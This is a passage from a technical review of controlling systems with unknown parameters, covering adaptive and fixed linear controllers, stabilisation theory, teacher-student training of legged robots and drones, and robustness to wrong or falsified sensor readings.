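| Anywhere from 0.5 to 2.0, constant or not | Stable | Stable | Stable |
| Constant, anywhere from 0 to 3 | Not for every θ | Stable | Stable |
| Free to jump between 0 and 3 | Unstable in the worst case | Unstable in the worst case | Stable |

The worst case may be too strict a standard if no opponent is choosing θ. Suppose a fair coin sets θ to 0 or 3 at each step. If the controller does nothing, the state reaches zero with probability 1, because it becomes zero the first time θ is 0. The average size of the state still grows by a factor of 1.5 per step, because a long run of threes makes it enormous.

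With noise, one step no longer reveals θ exactly. A disturbance w shifts the estimate by w/x₀, so the estimate is poor when the state is small. The controller's purpose is to keep the state small, which makes θ harder to estimate, so it faces the dual control problem again. Accurate estimates generally require "persistent excitation", movements varied enough to reveal every parameter. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) points out that many adaptive controllers have strong guarantees without it, because they learn only what they need for the task. The plant can therefore behave well even when the controller's estimate of θ is wrong.

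### What memory adds to a fixed linear controller

A controller can also use memory without estimating anything. For the plant above, take

uₜ = −1.5xₜ − 0.6xₜ₋₁.

For every constant θ from 0 to 3, the state oscillates and shrinks in the long run by a factor of about 0.77 per step. This rule is linear and never changes, yet it stabilizes the system over the whole range, which no fixed gain can do.

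*Benefits of Linear Dynamic State Feedback in Co-stabilization* (Zeng, Ozay and Sznaier, 2026) studies when one linear controller can stabilise both plants if θ has two possible constant values, both larger than 1 in absolute value. A fixed gain can do so exactly when the values are less than 2 apart. Letting the controller also use one earlier state raises the limit to 4. With enough memory, some linear controller works for any gap, but nobody knows in general how much memory a given gap requires.

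Zeng and colleagues also show that a standard design method can't find these controllers. The method requires a single quadratic measure of the state's size that shrinks in every plant, and giving the controller memory doesn't make this possible for any more problems. They instead try random changes to the gains and favour those that lower the cost. In their experiments on a plant with an unknown input strength, a single controller worked across a wider range of strengths when it had longer memory.

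Memory isn't enough for a linear controller to stabilise a system when the sign of the input's effect is unknown. Suppose the next state is either ax + bu or ax − bu, with a at least 1. A fixed gain that reduces the state in one plant enlarges it in the other, and Zeng and colleagues prove that no linear controller with memory can stabilise both. The obstacle is the restriction to linear rules rather than the missing measurement, because a nonlinear controller can easily stabilise both plants when there is no noise. It applies a small input, observes which way the state moves, and then steers accordingly.

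### One linear controller for two or three plants

Simultaneous stabilisation is the search for one linear controller that works for several given plants. The plants might be an aircraft at different speeds, or a machine before and after a component fails. The controller may have as much memory as it needs, but it must apply the same linear rule to every plant.

*Algebraic Design Techniques for Reliable Stabilization* (Vidyasagar and Viswanadham, 1982) shows that one controller can stabilise two plants if and only if a stable controller can stabilise a single related plant. A stable controller is one whose output would not grow without bound if it were disconnected from the plant. If one of the two plants is stable, the related plant is the difference between them.

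The case where one plant is zero shows where the extra condition comes from. Inputs to that plant have no effect, so the controller gets no feedback and must be stable by itself. A controller that stabilizes both the zero plant and a plant G must therefore be a stable controller that stabilizes G.

An earlier theorem by Dante Youla and colleagues tells the engineer when a stable controller exists. It uses the plant's transfer function, a ratio of two polynomials that describes how the plant turns inputs into outputs. The roots of the numerator are called zeros, and those of the denominator are called poles. In continuous time, the test looks at the real zeros that are not negative, including a zero at infinity if the transfer function vanishes there. A stable controller exists if and only if the number of real poles between each pair of these zeros is even. For example,

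(s − 1)/((s − 2)(s + 1))

has zeros at 1 and infinity with one pole between them, at 2, so no stable controller can stabilise it. Replacing s + 1 with s − 3 puts two poles between the zeros, and a stable controller then exists, even though the plant now has two unstable poles instead of one.

Vidyasagar and Viswanadham also find that if no single controller works for both of two plants with several inputs or outputs, an arbitrarily small change to one of the plants produces a pair for which some controller does. This isn't true of plants with one input and one output.

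The same reduction turns three plants into two that must share a stable controller, but there is no comparable test for that problem. Blondel and Gevers (1993), in *Simultaneous Stabilizability of 3 Linear-systems Is Rationally Undecidable*, prove that a certain kind of test can't exist. The question is whether any linear controller, however large, stabilises three given linear plants. No formula can answer it for all triples if the formula may only

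- add, subtract, multiply and divide the plants' coefficients
- compare the results with zero
- combine the comparisons with "and" and "or".

This result is narrower than the undecidability of POMDP problems, which rules out every algorithm. *Transcendence in Simultaneous Stabilization* (Bertilsson and Blondel, 1996) extends it to idealised machines that calculate with exact real numbers and can also find the roots of polynomials. The proof needs only the scalar plant with three constant values of θ. For any two values, some linear controller can handle both, but a linear controller can handle −β, 0 and β only if |β| is less than about 4.377. So one linear controller can handle −4, 0 and 4, but none can handle −5, 0 and 5.

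The general condition for three values of θ involves the elliptic modular function, which no finite combination of the permitted operations can reproduce. A computer can still evaluate this function as accurately as necessary, so it can settle any triple that doesn't lie exactly on the boundary, even for the plants used to prove the impossibility result.

It also disappears once the engineer limits the size of the controller. The controller then has a fixed number of coefficients, and a finite calculation can determine whether any choice of coefficients works, though it may take a very long time. Bertilsson and Blondel acknowledge that this makes the negative result less important in practice, where controller size is usually limited anyway.

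A related puzzle that Blondel posed, the "Belgian chocolate problem", remained open until 2026. Three-plant problems lead to the question of whether a single plant has a controller that is stable and whose zeros are also all stable. Blondel asked this about the plant

(s² − 1)/(s² − 2δs + 1).

As δ approaches 1, the plant's two unstable poles approach its unstable zero at s = 1, and control becomes harder. At δ = 1 it is impossible. Blondel originally asked about δ = 0.9, and researchers answered his question in 2002 when they used a random search to find a suitable controller of order eleven. By 2018, researchers knew only that the limit on δ lay between 0.9808 and 0.9996.

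In November 2026, Liu characterised the limit exactly and calculated it as about 0.987237. Ji, Wang and Yu (2026), in *The Exact Stabilizability Threshold for the Belgian Chocolate Problem*, proved the threshold by another route and verified it in Lean, a program that checks proofs. Their formula is

δ* = cos(πd/2),

where d is the probability that a randomly wandering particle leaves a certain region through one particular part of its edge. A controller exists for every positive δ below δ*, but none of finite size exists at δ* itself.

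### When measuring θ doesn't help to stabilise

In the scalar plant with a jumping θ, measurement makes the difference between success and failure. Blanchini (2000), in *The gain scheduling and the robust state feedback stabilization problems*, proves that for a large class of plants it makes no such difference. The plants have the form

dx/dt = a(x, θ) + b(x, θ)u,

and θ may vary over time in any way within a bounded set. If a scheduled controller u = Φ(x, θ) can stabilise the plant, then so can a blind controller u = Φ(x), provided that

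- time is continuous and the controller measures the whole state x
- for each fixed x, the set of all pairs [a(x, θ), b(x, θ)] is convex
- the scheduled controller is locally Lipschitz, which means that near any state its output changes at a limited rate as the state changes.

The minimax theorem suggests why this is true. A stabilised plant has a Lyapunov function V(x), a measure of distance from zero that always decreases. Its rate of decrease is linear in u and, separately, in the pair [a, b]. If each pair in a convex set has some input that makes V decrease, then, by the theorem, a single input makes V decrease for every pair in the set.

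For the plant dx/dt = θx + u, with θ between 0 and 3, the fixed controller u = −4x doesn't observe θ and gives dx/dt = (θ − 4)x. The state decays however θ varies within this range, because θ − 4 is always negative and the controller responds continuously.

In discrete time, the equivalence fails because the controller must hold each input for a whole step. *Stability Results for Continuous and Discrete Time Linear Parameter Varying Systems* (Blanchini, Miani and Savorgnan, 2005) shows this with the scalar plant used above, letting θ vary between −3 and 3. Whether a fixed gain works depends on the length of the step. If the controller acts on the continuous plant every τ seconds, for small τ, the next state is roughly (1 + τθ)x + τu. With τ = 0.1, the coefficient of x stays between about 0.7 and 1.3, a range much narrower than the limit of 2 for a fixed gain. Running a fixed controller faster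 can therefore sometimes remove the need to measure θ.

Blanchini and colleagues also show why convexity matters. Suppose the plant switches between

- dx/dt = x + u
- dx/dt = 2x − u.

A scheduled controller can use u = −3x for the first equation and u = 3x for the second. A fixed controller at x = 1 would need u to be both below −1 and above 2. Adding all the mixtures of the two plants would make the set convex and restore the equivalence, but only because the scheduled controller would then fail too, since the input has no effect in an equal mixture. Adding mixtures of the north and south winds closed the gap in the two-route drone example in the same way. This problem doesn't arise if the input matrix B is known and only A is uncertain. In continuous time, the equivalence then holds even for a plant that switches between separate values of θ.

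Measurement can still make the controller simpler. Blanchini proves that if a linear parameter-varying plant can be stabilised, a scheduled controller that is linear in x can always stabilise it, whereas a fixed controller may have to be nonlinear. Measurement can also reduce the control input. In the continuous example, the scheduled rule u = −(θ + 1)x guarantees the same minimum decay rate as u = −4x but uses only a quarter of the input at θ = 0.

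How much scheduling improves performance depends on the plant. *Revisiting and Generalizing the Dual Iteration for Static and Robust Output-Feedback Synthesis* (2020) gives a flight-control example in which the controller can measure one parameter but not the Mach number. A design that schedules on the measured parameter has a guaranteed bound of 3.30 on how strongly disturbances affect the aircraft, compared with 3.32 for a fixed robust design. According to the paper, the two bounds are not this close in general.

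A blind controller may even settle faster than one that knows the parameters. *Stabilization of uncertain linear dynamics* (2023) reports an example in which a robust controller stabilised the plant fastest, followed by the optimal controller for the true θ and then an adaptive controller. This is possible because minimising total cost does not necessarily give the fastest decay.

### When the measured parameter changes too fast

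Blanchini's theorem allows θ to vary in any way. Ordinary gain scheduling has no such guarantee, because the engineer designs each controller as if θ were constant. Shamma and Athans warn that a schedule can be stable at every fixed value of θ and still become unstable when θ changes.

In one example, the coefficients vary periodically, and a parameter a sets how strongly they vary. At a = 1.5, if the coefficients are frozen at their values at any instant, the system is stable and disturbances eventually decay like e^(−0.25t). But when the coefficients vary, the state can grow like e^(0.5t), because a stable system may amplify a disturbance before it decays. If the coefficients change at the right moments, the system keeps amplifying the disturbance.

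Bernhardsson and Åström show the same danger using a vibrating system that Shamma and Athans studied in 1991. The parameter θ, between −1 and 1, changes the system's stiffness. The scheduled controller gives the same good response for every constant θ, but the system becomes unstable when θ varies as cos(2t). Here θ varies at about twice the system's natural frequency, the rhythm at which someone standing on a swing bends and straightens to go higher.

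Shamma and Athans calculate a safe speed. Suppose that, for every frozen θ, the system amplifies disturbances by at most a factor m and then damps them at rate λ, so that their size never exceeds m·e^(−λt) times the original. The moving system is then stable if its matrix A changes at a rate below

λ²/(4m ln m).

With λ = 1, the limit is about 0.18 for m = 2 but only 0.011 for m = 10. If m = 1, no frozen system amplifies anything and θ may change at any speed. The formula limits only the speed of the change, so a schedule can cover a wide range if θ crosses it slowly. The limit is also conservative, because a system that exceeds it may still be stable.

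A slow sensor can make a scheduled controller perform worse than one that ignores the sensor. Suppose the scalar plant's controller receives each value of θ one step late and applies it as if it were current. The next state is then the change in θ multiplied by x. This works well if θ always changes by much less than 1 per step. But if θ alternates between 0 and 3, the state grows by a factor of 3 every step, while a fixed gain of 1.5 limits the growth to a factor of 1.5 per step.

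Similarly, if the reading is current but wrong by an amount e, the size of the next state is e times x, so the state still shrinks toward zero if the errors stay below some limit less than 1. *MAPS* (2025) proves a result of this kind for controllers that schedule on an estimate of θ. The plant remains stable if the estimation error is bounded and θ varies slowly, under further assumptions that include a single Lyapunov function for the whole range of θ.

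In LPV design, the engineer can specify from the start how fast θ may change, and the method looks for a schedule with a guarantee that covers all such changes. Allowing for faster changes can weaken the guarantee. *Hybrid Control Technique for Switched LPV Systems* (2026) designs a controller for magnetic bearings, which hold a spinning rotor in place without contact. With a conventional LPV design, the guaranteed bound on the effect of disturbances ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on the assumed rate of change. The paper instead divides the range of rotor speeds into regions and uses a separate Lyapunov function in each, so that the controller's gains within a region no longer depend on how fast the speed is changing.

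## How do robots trained with known parameters act without them?

A scheduled controller needs a sensor for θ, and a walking robot rarely has one. The right way to step depends on the friction underfoot, the weight on the robot's back and the wear in its motors. Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* that cameras and laser scanners can't reliably measure friction or how far the ground will give way. In a simulator, θ is already available. The program needs values for mass and friction to compute the robot's next position, so it can also pass those values to the policy.

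Robots like these get most of their practice in simulation. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a policy for a four-legged robot with 1.2 billion simulated steps, which took a day on a desktop computer. A real robot would have needed about 139 days of continuous walking, with constant falls at the start. Because training happens in simulation, the engineer can use the environment's parameters, θ, throughout, but the final controller must work without them.

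### Randomising the dynamics

The simplest design, domain randomisation, never gives θ to the policy. The simulator draws new values for friction, mass and other parameters in each practice run, and reinforcement learning improves one policy's average performance across those values.

A policy that reacts only to the current state tends to be overcautious. Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) explain why in *RAPTOR* for quadrotors (drones with four propellers). If a certain tilt is dangerous for a weak quadrotor but harmless for an agile one, the policy has to make the rescue manoeuvre whenever it reaches that tilt, even when it is flying the agile one.

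A policy with memory could infer which kind of quadrotor it is flying, but learning to do this and the task together by trial and error is hard. Lee and colleagues tried to train a policy that received only a history of the robot's body movements, and it failed to learn to walk on rough ground in a reasonable time. Several other designs therefore use θ as a training aid.

### Estimating θ from recent motion

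Yu, Tan and colleagues (2017), in *Preparing for the Unknown*, train two neural networks: a parameter-observing policy that takes the current state and θ as inputs, and an estimator that predicts θ from the last three states and actions. The estimator learns from simulator recordings, each labelled with the true θ. In operation, the policy receives the estimate in place of θ, a method called online system identification.

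At first, the policy did much worse with the estimator than with the true θ. The estimator had been trained only on recordings of the policy acting on correct parameters. In operation, a small error in the estimate led to a movement unlike any in the recordings, which led to a larger error. Yu and colleagues fixed this by letting the policy act on the estimates, recording the results alongside the true θ, and training the estimator again. After three to five rounds, the policy performed almost as well with the estimator as with the true θ.

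These tests used only simulated machines, such as a one-legged hopper and a cart that swings up a pole. In one test, the pole was up to 1.4 metres long, although the longest in training was 0.8 metres. The policy did better with an inaccurate estimate of θ than with the true value. Yu and colleagues suggest that the estimator was in effect switching between familiar settings until the pole stayed up.

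### Copying a teacher

Lee and colleagues also train two networks, but both are complete policies. Reinforcement learning trains a "teacher" that receives the shape of the ground around each foot, the contact forces and the friction. A "student" then learns to copy it using only a history from the sensors in the robot's body. The training minimises

(ā − a)² + (l̄ − l)²,

where ā and a are the actions of the teacher and the student, and l̄ and l are their internal summaries of the ground and the robot's contact with it. The student does the walking during this stage, and the teacher supplies the action it would have taken in each state. The student therefore gets corrections for its own mistakes, much as Yu and colleagues' estimator did.

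This was a large advance in 2020. The student policy controlled two robots through four one-hour missions in an underground robotics contest without a failure. It also enabled a robot to walk through mud and snow, although it had trained only on rigid ground. With a 10 kg load, almost a quarter of its weight, the robot still climbed steps up to 13.4 cm high, although the simulator had never included such a load.

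### Rapid Motor Adaptation

Kumar and colleagues combine the two approaches in Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA). Their θ consists of 17 numbers, which describe the load, the strength of each motor, the friction and the height of the ground. The method works as follows:

1. An encoder compresses the 17 numbers into a code of eight. A base policy takes this code along with the robot's state and previous action. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together.
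2. An adaptation module learns to estimate the code from the last half-second of states and actions. As in the earlier methods, its training data come from runs in which the policy acts on the module's own estimates.
3. On the real robot, the module updates its estimate ten times a second, while the base policy chooses an action a hundred times a second.

The code only has to lead to the right actions, so the module doesn't need to distinguish between parameters that affect the robot's motion in the same way.

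Kumar and colleagues compared several controllers in simulation to measure how much the code helps. They trained each kind three times and ran each trained policy for 1,000 episodes. The test parameters came from slightly wider ranges than those in training and changed about once a second on average.

| Controller | Success rate | Distance walked (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy with the true code | 76.2% | 1.35 |
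| Base policy with the estimated code (RMA) | 73.5% | 1.34 |
| Domain randomisation, with no code | 62.4% | 1.13 |
| Policy with estimates of the 17 parameters | 56.5% | 1.17 |
| Base policy with the adaptation module switched off | 52.1% | 1.15 |

Estimating the code closes about 80% of the gap in success rate between domain randomisation and the policy with the true code. Estimating the parameters themselves led to more failures than domain randomisation, which estimates nothing. The last row has the lowest success rate because, with the estimator switched off, the base policy relies on a code that no longer matches its surroundings. A policy trained to use θ can therefore do worse without it than a policy trained without it, so switching off the estimator is not a fair test of domain randomisation.

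With RMA, the real robot carried up to 12 kg, its own body weight, with a high success rate. With the module switched off, the robot rarely fell but stopped moving forward under loads above 8 kg. Kumar and colleagues did not test the randomised policy on the real robot, to avoid damaging it, so that policy's 11-point disadvantage was measured only in simulation.

### Robots in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has extended these methods to a wider range of machines. Eschmann and colleagues generated 1,000 simulated quadrotors and trained a separate teacher for each. Each teacher flies only one quadrotor, so it doesn't need θ as an input. Together, the teachers amount to a parameter-observing policy for 1,000 values of θ. The researchers then trained one small network with memory, the student, to copy all the teachers. The student flew ten real quadrotors, weighing from 32 g to 2.4 kg, and adapted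 to each within milliseconds. Training the teachers took about 34 hours on a laptop, and training the student took another two.

*Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Li, Ai and colleagues, 2026) describes a module that estimates damage to a legged robot as well as its load. The module detects a change in joint range or body weight within 0.4 seconds. A real robot kept walking with one leg locked or with a 5 kg load, while policies that couldn't adapt failed. The module estimates the physical parameters directly, which had worked badly for Kumar and colleagues. The task was probably easier here because only joint range and weight varied in the module's training data.

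The objects a robot handles also have unknown parameters. In *Adaptive-MHE* (2026), a four-legged robot pushes a box from smooth concrete onto a rough mat. A controller that assumed average friction pushed too weakly and stalled on the mat. A controller that re-estimated the friction during the push got the box to its target.

Estimators must discard old data at the right rate. *LLA-MPPI* (2026) describes a controller that compares up to a few hundred simulated versions of the robot's surroundings with the robot's recent motion. When friction changed during a run, the error was smallest with a history of about 25 steps. Shorter histories left too much measurement noise, and longer ones included data from before the change.

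Randomisation alone still fails in harsh conditions. In *Beyond Domain Randomization* (November 2026), a policy trained this way failed all five trials with a 15 kg load and all five on oily ground. The researchers then collected about 30 minutes of real data for each condition, used it to correct a learned model of the robot's dynamics, and trained the policy further in that model. The policy then succeeded in four of five trials with the load and all five on oil. This method works only for conditions that the operator can identify and collect data in beforehand.

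### The imitation gap

A teacher that receives θ gains nothing by testing for it, so a student that copies the teacher never learns to test. In the earlier two-route drone example, north and south winds are equally likely, and the drone can run one wind test without penalty that is right 80% of the time. The teacher is given the wind, so it skips the test and takes route A in a north wind and route B in a south wind. The student isn't given the wind, and half of its training examples show route A and half show route B.

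| Drone | Average success |
|---|---|
| Teacher, which receives the wind | 0.85 |
| Student that copies the teacher | 0.55 |
| Blind drone that always takes A | 0.60 |
| Blind drone that tests, then follows the reading | 0.73 |

A policy trained by copying chooses between the two actions with equal probability, which is worse than always taking A and far worse than testing. More examples wouldn't help, because none of them would include a test.

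Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, named this problem the imitation gap. They prove that a student with observation o learns the average of what the teacher does in all the states s that look like o:

π_student(o) = E[π_teacher(s) | o].

If actions are continuous and the student minimises squared error, it takes the average of the teacher's actions. If the teacher passes a tree on the left in one wind and on the right in another, a student that can't observe the wind could fly straight into the tree.

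In one example, an agent faces four doors. The first gives a reward of 1 but needs a long code, which is always the same. Of the other three, one gives a reward of 2 and two give -2, and their positions change every time. The teacher knows where the good door is and opens it. The student imitates the teacher by picking one of the three at random, which gives an average reward of -2/3, although it could get 1 by learning the code. Engineers often follow imitation with reinforcement learning, but here that works worse than reinforcement learning from scratch, because the student first has to unlearn its habit and then find the code by chance.

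Walking robots largely avoid this problem because ordinary steps reveal friction and weight. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury et al., 2022) gives conditions under which a student with memory eventually matches its teacher's average performance. The hidden parameter must stay fixed, the history must reveal it, early mistakes must be recoverable, and the student must practise on the situations its own actions lead to. In the two-route drone example, copying the teacher never produces the history that would reveal the wind.

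A student that learns only from recordings of the teacher can fail even when it has all the evidence it needs about θ. In the recordings, the teacher's past actions are good evidence about θ, because the teacher knew θ. The student may treat its own past actions as equally good evidence, although it chose them without knowing θ. Suppose that one of five levers is correct, the teacher pulls the correct one 95% of the time, and a light that is right 60% of the time shows whether each pull was correct. The student pulls a lever at random and the light signals a mistake. This should lower the odds of that lever relative to any other by a factor of 1.5. But in the recordings, a pull makes a lever 76 times as likely to be the correct one as any given other lever. If the student applies this to its own pull, the odds instead rise by a factor of about 51, even after accounting for the light, so it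 pulls the same lever again.

Swamy and colleagues call this latching. In a similar experiment with five choices, some students were still repeating their first choice after 2,000 steps, so they were right only a fifth of the time. Practising on their own actions fixed this whenever the signals carried any information.

The designs that estimate θ have a related weakness. Their policies train with the correct parameters or code, so they never practise taking a worse action now to learn something useful for later, as a Bayes-adaptive policy would.

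### Teachers that a student can copy

Weihs and colleagues' remedy, ADVISOR, lets the student ignore the teacher where copying can't work. An extra part of the student network learns by imitation alone. Where its predictions are far from the teacher's choices, the student probably lacks the information it would need. The weight on imitation in each state is

w = e^(−αd),

where d measures the disagreement and α sets how quickly the weight falls. The remaining weight, 1 − w, goes to reinforcement learning. In tests on the door problem, pure imitation scored −0.59, reinforcement learning alone scored 0, and the best fixed combination of the two scored −0.17. ADVISOR scored 1, the best possible result for an agent that doesn't know which door is good.

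ADVISOR keeps the teacher fixed, whereas Li, Xie and Lu (2025), in *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability*, train the teacher and the student together. In each round, the teacher improves a little using the hidden information and the student copies it. The teacher then resets to the student's policy, which discards whatever the student couldn't copy. They prove that, in an idealised version, the student improves just as it would under direct reinforcement learning, so it can learn to use the wind test if direct reinforcement learning would. The practical advantage is that the teacher does the difficult trial and error with full information.

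*RAIL* (2026) and *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) instead hide from the teacher anything that the student can't find out. If the wind were hidden, the teacher would have to use the test too, and the student could copy that. Both papers report better results than strong alternatives. However, hiding information makes the teacher less capable, because the extra information was given partly to make its training faster and more successful.

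### Training against an adversary

Domain randomisation samples dangerous environments no more often than harmless ones, so a rare danger has little influence on the policy. Adversarial training deliberately makes the dynamics worse. In *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs* (Wang, Gadot and colleagues, 2024), the simulator generates several possible next states at each step and picks one with probability proportional to e^(−v/κ), where v is the state's estimated value. A low κ makes bad outcomes much more likely. In one running task, this lowered the reward under the original dynamics but raised it when the dynamics changed.

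Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization under Dynamics Uncertainty*, combine two adversaries in a method called RAPO. A network decides, for each state and action, how strongly to favour bad next states in a similar way. This treats the uncertainty in each state as independent. A second mechanism changes the weights of a set of simulators that have different masses, friction and so on. If simulator k starts with weight ρₖ and the policy scores hₖ in it, its new weight is proportional to

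ρₖ · e^(−βhₖ).

If three simulators start with equal weight and the policy scores 1, 2 and 3 in them, then with β = 1 the simulator where the policy does worst gets 67% of the weight. Each adversary has a budget that limits how far it can move from the training distribution.

Kim and Sreenath tested RAPO on a simulated quadrotor that carries a load on a cable. In the normal range, the load weighed up to 0.25 kg and the cable was up to 0.5 metres long. They then doubled both limits and the range of random disturbances. The table shows how far the load strayed from its intended path, and how often the quadrotor crashed outside the normal range.

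| Training method | Error in normal range (cm) | Error outside it (cm) | Crashes outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (PPO) | 7.5 | 18.2 | 40% |
| Domain randomisation | 7.8 | 14.6 | 12% |
| Focus on the worst sampled environments (EPOpt) | 9.1 | 13.9 | 16% |
| Learned opponent that disturbs the system (RARL) | 8.4 | 15.2 | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 | 9.4 | 0% |

RAPO lost almost nothing in the normal range and did best outside it. Its lead in accuracy may be larger than the table shows, because the errors exclude flights that crashed. The crash rates are less certain because the paper bases them on 20 flights, but 12% and 16% of 20 aren't whole numbers, so part of the description must be wrong or incomplete. Even with no crashes in 20 flights, the true crash rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

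RAPO's main drawback is computation, because each training step has to run the whole set of simulators. A larger budget for bad next states can also lower performance under the training dynamics. Kim and Sreenath's bound on that loss grows with the square root of the budget, so quadrupling the budget doubles the bound. They didn't compare RAPO with a policy that estimates the load during flight, so the results don't show whether preparing for bad dynamics works better than identifying them.

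### Outside the training range

Several of these robots coped with conditions beyond their training. The RMA robot carried 12 kg after training with at most 6 kg. Eschmann and colleagues' policy flew a quadrotor with a thrust-to-weight ratio more than twice the highest in training. But these are individual successes, often in five trials or fewer, and none guarantees that the robot will be safe in the next unfamiliar condition.

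The statistical certificates described earlier can cover a learned policy, but only for environments drawn from the same distribution as the test environments. An engineer could certify RMA for loads of up to 12 kg by testing it on a fresh sample of such loads, but the certificate wouldn't apply to a 13 kg load. If the tests took place in a simulator, the certificate also wouldn't apply to sinking ground or anything else the simulator leaves out.

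RAPO's theory covers some dynamics that were never part of its training, as long as their distance from the training model is within a set limit. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite if the new dynamics can produce an outcome that the training model rules out. In a simulator without randomness, a load heavier than any in training will usually move the robot to a state that no training load would have produced. The distance is then infinite, so the guarantee doesn't cover the heavier load, however large the limit. Random disturbances can make the distance finite, but the engineer would still have to show that it is within the limit for that load.

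## Which assumption suits which deployment?

In a simulator, θ is always available and always correct. In the field, a reading may arrive late, contain an error or come from someone who wants the controller to fail. An engineer choosing between the two assumptions can start with six questions:

- Will θ arrive before the first action that nobody can undo?
- How often will the reading be wrong, and by how much?
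- Will θ stay the same for as long as the controller relies on the reading?
- Is there time to compute a policy for θ, or to look one up?
- Could someone falsify the reading?
- Must someone approve one fixed policy in advance?

A parameter-observing policy suits the drone of Badings and colleagues because its operators know the weather before take-off. Only the last question could cause trouble, since the drone's certificate doesn't cover any particular policy. A regulator who had to approve a policy in advance would need a prepared map from θ to policies, which is one fixed rule but still needs θ as an input.

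### When the reading is wrong

Suppose the two-route drone receives a wind reading that is wrong with probability m. It takes route A after a "north" reading and route B after a "south" reading. In a north wind it therefore takes A with probability 1 − m and B with probability m, so it succeeds with probability

0.9(1 − m) + 0.2m = 0.9 − 0.7m.

In a south wind, the same calculation gives 0.8 − 0.5m.

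| Chance of a wrong reading | North wind | South wind | Worst case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

A blind policy can guarantee a success probability of at most 0.55, by flipping a fair coin. Following the reading guarantees more as long as m, the probability of a wrong reading, is below 0.5. The limit is lower for an operator who cares about the average over equally likely winds. A blind drone that always takes A averages 0.60, while following the reading averages 0.85 − 0.6m, which falls below 0.60 once m exceeds 5/12, or about 0.42. If a contract requires success with probability 0.75 in both winds, the readings can be wrong at most 10% of the time.

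The error rate has to hold in each wind separately. Suppose north winds blow on 10% of days, and the sensor always ices up in them and reports "south", but is right on all other days. Its overall accuracy is 90%, yet the drone succeeds with probability only 0.2 when the wind is from the north.

Delay makes a reading less reliable, just as sensor error does. If the wind switches between north and south with probability 0.1 each hour, a reading that was correct when taken is wrong with probability 0.1 after one hour, 0.24 after three and 0.43 after nine. At nine hours, the drone does better on average if it ignores the reading and always takes A.

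Experiments with learned policies show the same pattern. In *Disentangled Multi-Context Meta-Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained a policy for a four-legged robot that receives a code describing the terrain and the robot's own properties. On steep simulated stairs, it succeeded in 94.6% of 2,000 trials with the correct code and 66.2% with a wrong one. A policy trained without any code succeeded in 79.0%. The policy that receives the code would therefore succeed more often overall if the code were wrong in this way less than about 55% of the time.

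That error was severe because the wrong code described stairs going down when the robot had to climb, and gave random values for the robot's properties. In a separate test on flat ground, Kim and colleagues gave an unloaded robot the code for a 9 kg load. It walked with its body about 6 cm higher, apparently compensating for the load it wasn't carrying. A wrong θ had an even worse effect on Rickard and colleagues' drone, which missed its target level in 74.9% of cases.

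Training a policy on inaccurate readings of θ can make it less sensitive to them, but this doesn't always work. In the experiments in *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (2023), two policies that received θ did worse as the readings became noisier, while a policy that never received θ was unaffected. Adding noise during training made one of the two more robust and the other worse.

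### When someone can falsify the reading

An attacker who always reverses the wind reading sets m to 1 and lowers the drone's worst case to 0.20, below the blind policy's 0.55. If the drone knew that every reading was false, it could do the opposite of what each one suggested. But the attacker could then send "north" every day, and the reading would contain no information. If an attacker controls the drone's only source of wind readings, the drone can't guarantee more than 0.55.

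Recent research finds this weakness in many kinds of system. In *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits*, Telikani and Gandomi (2026) study programs that repeatedly choose an option, such as which film to recommend, based on a description of the current situation. They show that an attacker can make these choices much worse by slightly changing the description, even without access to the program's internal workings.

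Inferring θ from experience doesn't remove the danger, because an attacker can also corrupt the experience. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) considers policies that work out their task from past actions and rewards when an attacker has altered some of those rewards. Its defence is to train the policy alongside simulated attackers, one for each task. Only a policy that ignores every signal about θ is immune to false information about it, and even that policy may still depend on other sensors, such as those that measure its position.

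A guarantee against attacks needs some limit on the attacker. *Stochastic Tube-based Model Predictive Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) limits how often false data occur, which corresponds to a limit on m, but lets them be arbitrarily far from the truth. *Secure estimator design for Lur'e-type systems with nonuniformly and synchronously sampled measurements* (Gootzen and Chong, 2026) instead limits how many sensors the attacker controls. It presents an estimator for power grids whose accuracy doesn't depend on the attack, provided that fewer than half the sensors are under attack and the time between measurements never exceeds a set limit.

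The drone example shows why the number of sensors matters. Suppose each uncompromised wind sensor is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, and an attacker can take over one sensor and make it always report the wrong wind. The table gives the drone's worst case.

| Design | No attack | One sensor falsified |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a single sensor | 0.750 | 0.200 |
| Two sensors, and a coin toss if they disagree | 0.750 | 0.515 |
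| Three sensors, follow the majority | 0.786 | 0.705 |
| Blind coin toss | 0.550 | 0.550 |

Adding a second sensor does not help with accidental errors here, because the drone falls back on the coin too often, but it prevents most of the damage from an attacker. With three sensors, the drone can outvote the false one and still benefit from knowing the wind. If the attacker controls two of the three, though, the majority is always wrong and the worst case is 0.200 again. The same happens if a single cause, such as ice, makes two sensors give the same wrong reading.

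### Patients whose type nobody can diagnose

In Raskin and Sankur's example of two patient populations, doctors do not observe θ, so the treatment guideline has to work without it. Raskin and Sankur add that a planner may prefer a single strategy even when the environments can be told apart, because designing several can cost too much.

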